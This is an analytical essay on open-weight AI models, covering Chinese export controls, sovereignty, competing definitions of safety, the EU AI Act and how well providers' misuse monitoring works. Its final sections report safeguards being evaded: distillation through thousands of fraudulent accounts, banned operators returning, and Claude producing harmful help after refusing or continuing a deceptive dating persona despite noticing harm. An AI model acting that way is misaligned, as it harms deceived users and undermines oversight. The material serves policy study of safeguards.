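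Even an automatic licence is a change, because the state could later start refusing it. The models trained on core data could not be published at all. The ministries could also change the thresholds or drop the easier treatment for open source in a later revision, and they describe such revisions as routine.

In June the United States cut foreigners off from a hosted model, whereas the Chinese draft would leave hosted access alone and control the transfer of the technology. A country that relies on American hosted models and Chinese weights is therefore exposed to decisions by both governments, but it is unlikely to lose the models and the weights at the same time.

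China's commerce ministry says the rules do not target any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). But it also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a government's access may come to depend partly on whether it joins.

#### Registration and later releases

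One part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, and they must do so until the revised catalogue comes into force. The rule covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, including deals already under way. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They have to name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, which is easier to do for a sale than for a file that anybody can download.

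On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. English-language reports described the registration as approval, though the interim rule only calls for companies to register.

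The best evidence that open releases can continue is that Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model has well over 2 trillion parameters, so it would have been an obvious one to block if Beijing had wanted to keep its best models in China.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and the final catalogue may differ from the draft. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) offers a more commercial interpretation, in which companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gets more oversight of sensitive transfers. So far, K3.1 Pro's release fits the second interpretation better. For a government planning for the next ten years, which interpretation is right probably matters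 less than the fact that Beijing will decide whether Chinese companies can keep releasing open-weight models.

### An ageing copy as a floor

Supporters of open weights can accept nearly all of this and reply that even an ageing copy guarantees a minimum capability that nobody can take away. A country with K3.1 Pro on its own disks will always have at least that model. Each new release raises the minimum, and if the releases stop, the minimum stays the same. The Chinese draft wouldn't lower it either, because its controls don't cover technology that is already public.

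Zingg and colleagues accept that a nation may be able to use old models indefinitely, but point out that such models become outdated as others improve. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that summarises taxpayers' letters well enough for a tax office today should still do so in 2030, because the letters will not be much harder. When tax rules change, the office can give the model the new rules to read or fine-tune it on them.

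Defending computer networks is different, because an unchanged model becomes less useful as attackers get newer ones. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best hosted model on 3 December. If nobody published stronger weights, it would be 458 days behind a year later, and a security team that had only K3.1 Pro would face attackers with more than a year's advantage.

The copy also needs a working computer. An article in Lawfare compares China's open weights with the subsidised equipment China supplied for Ethiopia's telephone network two decades ago. Ethiopia came to depend on the network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power. The article rightly calls open weights useless without the technology around them, but a model file is easier to move than a telephone network. K3.1 Pro runs on both American and Chinese chips, so neither country alone can make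 the file useless. A country that could buy chips from neither would struggle to run the model once its existing chips wore out.

A court might also stop a government from using a model it has already downloaded. Developers train models on text from the internet, some of it under copyright, and Zingg and colleagues warn that users could face legal liability or lose access to a model as a result. They think the risk is greater for models with published training data, which anyone can search for copyrighted work, and for prominent users such as governments. A ministry would have to comply if its own country's courts ordered it to stop using a model, even though the developer couldn't enforce a recall.

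These limits weaken the reply but don't defeat it. A country that relies entirely on hosted models would have nothing to fall back on if it were cut off. With an old model in reserve, it would lose quality and speed but could keep essential services running while it looked for another supplier. Having this fallback also strengthens its position in negotiations. This isn't full sovereignty, but most countries can't get much closer in the next few years at a price they would pay.

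More countries could also help to improve the open models that governments can fall back on. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 national language-model projects publish their weights or plan to. Switzerland, Spain, Italy and India all have projects that train from scratch, and a good model from any of them could become a foundation for others if American and Chinese companies stop publishing theirs. Governments that cannot afford to train a model alone might do better to fund one of these projects together than to fine-tune Llama separately.

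In the meantime, a government that cannot afford to run a strong model can still store a copy cheaply. Even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive. The government could download each strong model when it comes out, test it on rented machines and store it. It should also check the files against the developer's published hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If it waits until the original download page is gone, it may have to get the model from a stranger, and Zingg and colleagues describe attackers who add a backdoor to a popular model and offer it under the same name.

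## How the definition of safety decides the answer

A government that stores a copy of every strong open-weight model is safer in one respect, because nobody can cut off its access. Dario Amodei would see danger in the same files, because nobody can withdraw or repair them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of open weights both start from this fact. Supporters like it because it prevents any single company from controlling who uses a model.

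People in this debate disagree partly because they use the word "safe" in at least five ways. A release can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another, so it helps to separate the senses before asking whether it is good or bad that a release cannot be revoked.

### Five meanings of "safe"

Amodei mostly uses "safety" to mean that the developer can intervene. He writes for Anthropic that open-weight models may carry a higher risk, and all his reasons concern losing the power to guard, monitor or withdraw them. A model that somebody can fix is safer in this sense than one with the same fault that nobody can fix.

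OpenAI and Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupted their operations. OpenAI told the US government that this would have been impossible if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through the company. The example appears in a note to *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of an older study by the Commerce Department's NTIA. But the agency also concluded from the case that hackers may use hosted models even when open ones are available.

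Others consider a release safe if it adds little marginal risk. *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, defines this as the extra risk compared with existing models and with tools that don't use AI. Under a framework they had helped build, the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. They wrote in March 2024, so the estimate for software flaws is a poor guide to models like Mythos 5. NTIA called the marginal risk of open models for military research unknown.

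A dangerous model can pass this test if people can already get something just as dangerous. The same model might be unsafe to publish in January but safe in June if a competitor has released an equally dangerous one in between, while Amodei's test would give the same result in both months.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* often treats safety as the ability of outsiders to inspect the model. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer. That standard is reasonable for products a company can recall. It suits released weights less well because nobody can recall them, so by the time a harm is demonstrated, it is too late to keep the model private.

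*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the inspection argument. It is the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 experts. The paper argues that openness can make AI safer by letting independent people examine models, fix problems locally and bring in views from different cultures. It also describes how hosted services hinder researchers, who may need the probability score behind each verdict to measure how well a system separates harmful from harmless text. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure service did not supply these scores.

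About half of the people who wrote the proceedings worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Mozilla, Hugging Face and Meta. The proceedings also shift from one meaning of safety to another. To support openness, they cite officials at the US cybersecurity agency, who say that security experts generally favour publishing tools that can be used for both attack and defence, partly because attackers will often get them anyway. That claim is about marginal risk and would hold even if nobody ever inspected the tools.

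Inspection doesn't strictly require irrevocable release. A developer could lend the weights to approved researchers and take them back later. The researchers would see as much as they would in a published model, but they would depend on the developer's goodwill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

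He is worried about safety in another sense, which is that nobody should be able to take the service away. The signatories of the July letter include this under "safety and security" when they warn about single points of failure. François and colleagues also count protection from a provider's unexpected updates as a safety benefit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both kinds of model, prefers open weights for work that needs an audit trail for a regulator or a court.

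*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) explains that engineers who study accidents in aircraft and cars define safety by the losses they want to prevent, such as death, injury and damage to property. If a hospital relies on a model to spot dangerous drug combinations and the provider switches it off, a patient could die. By the engineers' definition, that shutdown is a safety failure, even if the model worked perfectly until then. The same shutdown at an online shop seems to be only a reliability problem.

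The remaining meaning of safety, that the whole deployment is secure, comes from the same engineers. They treat safety as something that emerges from a complete system, including the people in it. A self-driving car's safety, for example, depends on how its software works with the brakes and whether a warning reaches the driver in time. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety because it concerns a particular use. AI companies usually test "upstream" safety, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb or could evade human control.

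Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is almost entirely a problem to address downstream of the model. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may contain an urgent deadline and a link to click, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the defences belong where the attack arrives, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

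This argument is persuasive about phishing, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* goes further and calls blanket statements unhelpful, since some measures work best inside the model and others in the system around it. The reply is especially strong for open weights, because once a developer publishes a model, the developer's own safety work survives only in the weights, and other people are responsible for all safeguards downstream.

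Supporters of open weights cite the view that safety is a property of the deployment because it seems to make releasing weights matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor say that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety, but they grant that providers of hosted models have an advantage in monitoring, which is also part of a deployment. An analyst may be able to compare an account's past requests with a real attack, whereas a model has to evaluate each request as it comes. They also think the threat of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter some people.

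Paris and Rismani apply the same reasoning to openness. They imagine an organisation that publishes a language model for a minority dialect, with its code and training data, so that speakers can adapt it. The speakers may be unable to afford the computing power, may not know that "open source" means they can change the model, or may need the organisation's help every time something breaks. In each case the release is fully open but the speakers gain little independence, which suggests that publishing a model is not enough to make people autonomous, just as it is not enough to make them safe.

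### The same file in a hospital and in an attacker's hands

Suppose a hospital downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro to summarise patients' notes, and a criminal downloads the same file to help break into hospitals and demand ransoms. No one can recall either copy. The table shows how this affects safety under each definition.

| What "safe" means | Hospital running a local copy | Attacker running the same file |
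|---|---|---|
| The developer can intervene | Less safe, since a repair arrives only if the hospital installs it | Less safe, since nobody can close an account or refuse a request |
| The release adds little marginal risk | Little change, since the hospital means no harm | Less safe if the attacker had no equally good tool, otherwise little change |
| Outsiders can inspect the model | Safer, since testers can always examine the exact version in use | Little gain, since testers can find a danger but cannot remove it from this copy |
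| Nobody can take the service away | Safer | Less safe for the victims, since the attacker has the same guarantee |
| The whole deployment is secure | Depends on the hospital's staff, filters and updates | Depends mostly on the defences of the hospitals under attack |

Only the definition in the first row, safety as the developer's power to intervene, counts against both the hospital's copy and the attacker's. Anyone who holds it will therefore oppose irrevocable release, whichever user they have in mind. Someone who defines safety as a guaranteed service will welcome release for the hospital's sake but should also worry about the attacker, who gets the same guarantee because a developer cannot publish the weights to one and not the other.

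The bottom row is the least decisive and probably the most useful to the hospital. François and colleagues mention speech-to-text tools that doctors use to write up consultations. Researchers found that these tools had inserted racial remarks, violent language and treatments that no doctor had given. No attacker was involved, and the same problem could occur with a hosted or a local model. The patient's safeguard is a doctor who reads the record before signing it.

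A hospital that switches to a local model also takes on filtering work that it may not have noticed the provider doing. Most hosted models come with input and output filters, but the user of an open-weight model has to choose and connect them, and François and colleagues describe the available tools as duplicated and often incompatible. If safety is judged across the whole deployment, a small hospital without technical staff might be safer with a hosted model, even though somebody abroad could switch it off.

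### Whose safety, and who is trusted to act

The meanings of safety also differ in whom they protect. Amodei asks for the power to intervene mainly to protect people who never use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus. He relies on the developer to act for them, and in practice also on whichever government can give the developer orders. The European Commission's reaction in June 2026 suggested that one can share Washington's concerns about a model and still object to how Washington acts on them.

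A guaranteed service protects whoever runs the model but relies on them to behave well. This is attractive if one pictures a hospital or a dissident running the model, but much less so with a criminal.

In principle, marginal risk covers everybody, since it counts all the harm a release adds. But nobody can act on a revised estimate once the weights are out, so it matters a lot who makes the first one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers should make it. A developer that shows its own model can hack has no simple way to prevent attackers from using that skill, because defenders need it too. If it released the model, it would have to admit knowing that the model could be used for attacks, so it has an incentive not to look very hard. They prefer outside testers, but caution that when they wrote, much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons had come from groups backed by a few funders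 in the effective altruism movement.

Both sides' examples leave some people out. In Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, an earlier account of the Columbia Convening, participants complained that companies preparing to launch a product define harm narrowly for practical reasons. They mentioned automated decisions about public benefits and the use of AI in war, and said that no model is safe for everyone. If a welfare office wrongly rejects a woman's claim, neither a kill switch in California nor the office's own copy of the weights helps her. She needs an official who can overturn the decision. Only the deployment meaning of safety takes much account of her, and only if somebody counts her as part of the system.

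That definition also spreads the work of protection widely. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. Anyone can now generate a realistic photograph, for example, so everybody has to find other ways to judge whether a photograph is genuine. A hospital has to buy better email filters even if it has never used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, on the principle that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This would reach cloud companies that rent out Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not a criminal who runs the model on his own machines.

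### What the EU's AI Act counts as safe

Lawmakers have to define safety, and those in the EU have in effect defined it differently for different models. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places duties on companies that put general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of task) on the European market. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties as they stood on 27 July 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

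An open-source developer is exempt from both documentation duties if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a developer outside the EU may also be exempt from appointing a representative there.

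The Commission's two reasons are that open models support research and innovation, and that their openness provides transparency. The second reason relies on a definition of safety that is written into the law, in which a model is safer if people can inspect it, so a regulator needs less paperwork about a model that anyone can examine.

This slightly overstates what open weights reveal. The exemption waives documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model, what data it used and how much energy the training took, and nobody can learn those things from the weights. The public summary of training data fills part of the gap, but a developer could qualify for the exemption without publishing its test results.

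Many open-weight models don't qualify for the open-source exemptions. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* lists licence terms that rule a model out, such as a limit to research or non-commercial use, or a requirement to get another licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model.

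#### The limit at systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. That effect can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. K3.1 Pro would be an obvious candidate by one route or the other.

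Above this line, the developer has the same duties whether or not the weights are public. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Some of these duties fit published weights badly. There is little point in protecting weights against theft once anyone can download them, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will learn of an incident only if somebody reports it.

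Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power depends on the developer being able to intervene. Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model from Europe if the Commission asked, but Moonshot could not recall the copies of K3.1 Pro already downloaded in Europe.

The Act favours openness for weaker models because it lets outsiders inspect them, but ignores openness for the strongest models because of what they might do. The *International AI Safety Report* draws a similar line. The Act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but it makes the assessment before release more important, because the powers available after release are much weaker.

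It is unclear whether the scheme accounts for marginal risk. A developer whose model passes the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission spells out one such argument, that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones. A developer might instead argue that its model is very capable but that equally capable weights are already public. The Commission allows for "other reasons" in its guidance but does not say whether this would be one.

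#### The 2026 amendments

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 but did not change the treatment of open general-purpose models. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, which contain the rules on systemic risk and the open-source exemption. Enforcement for these models did change that summer, since the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August.

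The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deals with open releases in one place, its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those that foreseeably do it because they lack adequate safeguards. An explanatory passage distinguishes providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a website, from those that do not. A provider with control may have to follow up reports of misuse. When people get round the safeguards, any provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its system. What is reasonable depends partly on the method of release, "such as open-source releases".

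European lawmakers recognize that an open-source developer can't do everything a website operator can, and they ask less of it after release. That is fair to the developer, but less obviously fair to the person pictured, who suffers the same harm either way. It also matters legally whether a system produces such images without "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether an hour of fine-tuning to remove a safeguard counts as significant, and the answer may matter a great deal for open-weight models.

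The rules on high-risk uses matter more to the hospital. They use the deployment meaning of safety and apply to the AI system in its setting, whether the model inside it is open or closed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed most of these rules, until December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets essential public services and until August 2028 for AI built into medical devices. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't normally take on the duties of a model developer. The Commission's threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

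None of these provisions treats being cut off from a model as a safety failure. The EU deals with that risk separately, in its plans for data centres and digital sovereignty, so officials deciding whether a model is too dangerous to stay on the market do not have to consider how withdrawing it would affect the hospitals that depend on it.

### What remains once everyone agrees on the words

Suppose that both sides gave up the word "safe" and talked only about losses. They could still disagree about whether a developer should publish a particular model or only host it. Publishing adds some harm that monitoring would have prevented, and avoids some loss from cut-offs. A simple way to compare them is:

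Added harm = p × h × m × T

Avoided cut-off loss = q × c × d

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a serious danger comes to light after release | 0.1 |
| h | Harm per month if it does | 100 |
| m | Share of that harm that central monitoring would prevent | 0.5 |
| T | Months until equally capable weights exist anyway | 8 |
| q | Chance that users of the hosted model are cut off | 0.3 |
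| c | Cost per month of a cut-off | 50 |
| d | Length of the cut-off in months | 0.6 |

The added harm includes m because people also misuse hosted models, so the release adds only the misuse that a provider would have stopped. It includes T because attackers would have had an equal model anyway once somebody else published one. The value of d is about 18 days, the length of the suspension in June.

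With these numbers the added harm is 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 × 8, or 40, and the avoided loss is 0.3 × 50 × 0.6, or 9, so the developer should keep the weights private. If an equal model is only one month away, the added harm falls to 5 and the developer should publish. The harm and the loss are equal when T is 1.8 months. Publishing is also the better choice if T stays at 8 but the cut-off lasts three months, because the avoided loss then rises to 45. Two people could therefore agree on every other number and reach opposite conclusions if one expects another episode like June's and the other fears a long break with the United States.

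Several of the values, including c, are harder to choose than they look. The value of c should include only what a local copy would have saved. For most of Anthropic's customers in June, that was probably close to zero because they still had Opus 4.8. It would be large if every good hosted model disappeared at once.

T depends on who is deciding. If three companies each expect a rival to publish within a month, each can set T at 1 and publish, and all three forecasts come true. A government writing a rule for all three has to use the time until somebody the rule can't reach publishes, which might be much longer. Mishcon de Reya writes that closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome, but T measures that time, and eight months to repair software or prepare a vaccine could be worth a lot.

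The value of h depends on how capable the model is. Mishcon de Reya considers the case for restricting weights much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking. The companies that do the monitoring hold most of the evidence on m.

Better evidence could narrow all these disagreements, but it would help less with disagreement over how to treat rare disasters. In the example, a dangerous release does 400 units of harm in one case out of ten, and a cut-off does 30 units in three cases out of ten. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome will give the dangerous release more weight than its average harm of 40 units suggests.

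People who agreed on every number and on how to treat disasters might still disagree about the decision, because the two losses fall on different people. The 40 units of added harm fall on the victims of attacks, who could be anywhere, while the 9 units of cut-off loss fall on people who lost a hosted model they depended on. Suppose that all of the cut-off loss falls on Finland and that Finland suffers a twentieth of the added harm. For Finland, publication then adds 2 units of harm and avoids a loss of 9, so a Finnish minister has good reason to want the weights published. The US government can't be cut off against its will by its own export order, so its q is close to zero for this purpose, and publication brings it added harm with almost no avoided loss to offset it.

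Subtracting one loss from the other makes sense if one person bears both, but if different people bear them, someone must judge how much a Finnish patient's treatment should count against the safety of a stranger whose employer gets hacked. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by asking whether those who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. Here nobody has a way to collect the money, because a hospital that benefits from its local copy won't know whom attackers robbed using another copy, and an attack may leave no evidence of which model was used.

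The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for harm, since it decides whether to release a model's weights and may profit from that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but that the law has no tool to make them. Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent for whether a company would be negligent if it published a model that later enabled a large attack. A developer that keeps its weights private also doesn't usually compensate anyone for the treatment a hospital couldn't give while its hosted model was switched off. Whether or not it releases the weights, the developer bears little of the resulting harm.

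## How well central monitoring works

The last example used an invented figure for how much of the harm from a dangerous model central monitoring would prevent, which was half. Nobody has measured the real share. The main evidence comes from AI companies' reports of misuse they found on their own services. According to these reports, monitoring catches a good deal of misuse, but often after some harm has happened, and some of the people it catches come back.

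### From a flagged request to a ban

Providers monitor use with classifiers that check requests for dangerous content and other programs that look for irregular activity, such as signs that many accounts belong to one operator. Investigators then follow up suspicious cases, try to work out who is responsible and ban every account they can link to the operation. The provider may warn other AI companies, social media platforms and governments, and it uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards. It can also withdraw a model, but this cuts off honest users too.

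Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and this project was to take place at a military institute.

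The classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and told governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

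Detection worked well. Investigators uncovered a whole network from one blocked request, which nobody could have done if the scientists had run a downloaded model. The ban was much less effective, and Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published its report in September.

### What monitoring has caught

OpenAI has published similar reports since early 2024. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes cases including romance scams and covert influence operations. Google published a report in 2026 on attempts to distil its models. Anthropic's September report is unusually detailed about how far each operation had got.

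| Operation | Reported scale | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance company profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | More than 255 fake accounts prepared | Still a pilot, with no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets |
| French advertising company running fake news sites | About 70 sites and at least 8,913 articles | Published, but with few signs of real readers |
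| Chinese app studio passing off AI personas as people on dating apps | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Already deceiving paying users |
| Lone activist hacking European political groups | 42 targets | Inside at least 14 of them, with stolen personal data published |
| Consultant building a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | About 25 million SIM cards | Deployed, and still running after the ban |

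The first two cases show the advantage of monitoring the model itself. A social media company usually sees an influence operation only once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see someone planning it. Anthropic traced all 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account.

Hacking leaves providers less time to respond. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters broke into one software company and began stealing data in bulk within hours. One of them took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A provider that needs several days to connect the accounts and identify the operator will be too late to stop such a theft, though it may prevent the next one. Anthropic also acted against a Russian espionage operation, but only after the operation had taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body.

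The reports contain much less information about how long misuse went on before anyone noticed. Anthropic seldom gives both the date an operation began and the date it banned the accounts. When it gives some indication of the duration, it is usually weeks. The activist worked for a month using access stolen from Anthropic's customers, and one of the ShinyHunters criminals used a stolen customer key for about three weeks. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

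### What it missed

Anthropic did not find all of these operations itself. It learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators, and of a Kenyan one from OpenAI, which had seen similar activity on its own service. The Kenyan case is a good example of companies sharing information, but it also means Anthropic's own systems had not flagged the operation.

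Claude's refusals were unreliable too. It first refused a Chinese police academy student's request for a report on people who might cause unrest, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, it helped a state security bureau over many sessions, and no safeguard stopped it. A weapons group in northern Yemen had many requests blocked, but still got enough help with guidance software to test-fire a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

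The dating apps show how hard it can be to recognise misuse from a conversation. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users said they were seriously ill, but kept playing the part.

Some requests get through because the provider has decided to allow them. One person spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on toxins that could become either painkillers or poisons, also with little interference. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier mainly to stop novices from making known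 weapons, so these cases fell outside its purpose.

### The Alibaba allegation

In the largest case, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of distilling Claude without permission, in a letter to US senators dated 10 June 2026. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Anthropic had also told White House officials.

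In September Anthropic gave a much higher figure, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added. But even if all the exchanges in the June letter took place in May and early June, the September total includes at least 122 million others. Either the campaign continued at a larger scale after Anthropic reported it to the Senate, or the first count missed most of it. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, which gives some support to the first explanation.

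Earlier bans had not deterred other Chinese companies either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. All three companies appear again in the September report, which attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July.

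A provider cannot recall answers that others have already copied. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way. If a company distils a hosted model and publishes the result, some of the hosted model's abilities end up in weights that nobody can withdraw. The original provider loses some of the control it hoped to retain by keeping its own weights private.

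#### Alibaba's response

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not publicly addressed the accusation by 8 July, according to Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic's Claude Code as of July 10* (2026). By then it had told employees to stop using Anthropic's products. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns* cites a CNBC report that Alibaba had put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a list of high-risk software.

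Alibaba said it banned Claude Code because of the risk of a back door. The tool had attracted scrutiny for features that could identify users linked to China, according to thenote.app's *Alibaba Bans Employees From Using Anthropic's Coding Tool Over Distillation Scandal*. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese companies from using its models, so the ban suggests that some employees were using Claude anyway, but it is little evidence of whether the Qwen lab was distilling it.

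Others in China defended the company. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng said that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of buying copied conversations with Claude. China's commerce ministry answered a separate American accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

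Distillation is common, as Tian and the ministry say, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate when the model's owner permits it. The dispute is about whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to do it without permission. Outsiders cannot settle that without the account records, which Anthropic holds.

By writing to the Senate, Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not solve the problem alone. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* expresses doubt that the United States can stop the practice at all.

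### What the providers' reports cannot show

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these reports, because Anthropic does not know how many people misused Claude without being noticed. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical ones. A longer list of cases next year could mean that misuse has grown or that Anthropic has become better at finding it.

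The word "disrupted" can also overstate what a provider achieved. In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines the word as banning every account it could link to an operation. It banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system, for example, but the system runs on local models that Anthropic cannot reach. The intelligence service can still use the system to compile a file on any phone number without being asked for a court order.

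Anthropic has reasons to make its monitoring look good. It sells access to hosted models, was preparing to list on the stock market, and wants Washington to act against the Chinese companies it accuses. But it admits many failures in the September report, which makes the report more believable. Outside accounts also support parts of what it says about the operations. Microsoft had separately described the Russian group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, and journalists had written about the surveillance company's product in 2023. However, these accounts cannot show what share of all misuse Anthropic catches.

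The report's most reassuring finding is that only one case of misuse, involving distillation, used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to their stronger safeguards, but few people had a chance to misuse either model. Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos was available only to selected organisations.

Better evidence that the safeguards matter comes from how people responded to them. Researchers at Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. The bird flu researcher could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that help to be little more than clerical. Both continued their work but had to use less suitable alternatives.

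### Where banned users go

People who lose access to one model can often use another. Zhipu's researchers turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker. The chikungunya platform began sending biology questions to models that refused less often.

OpenAI has for some time seen threat actors turn to more than one company's models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent Chinese surveillance operation that used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American lab. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. By February 2026, OpenAI had concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity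 was seldom limited to one platform.

When someone moves from one hosted model to another, the first provider can warn the second, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, but it has no provider to warn if they move to an open-weight model on their own machines. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan, was already running a local model alongside it. Britain's cyber agency has since reported that attackers are using cheap open models.

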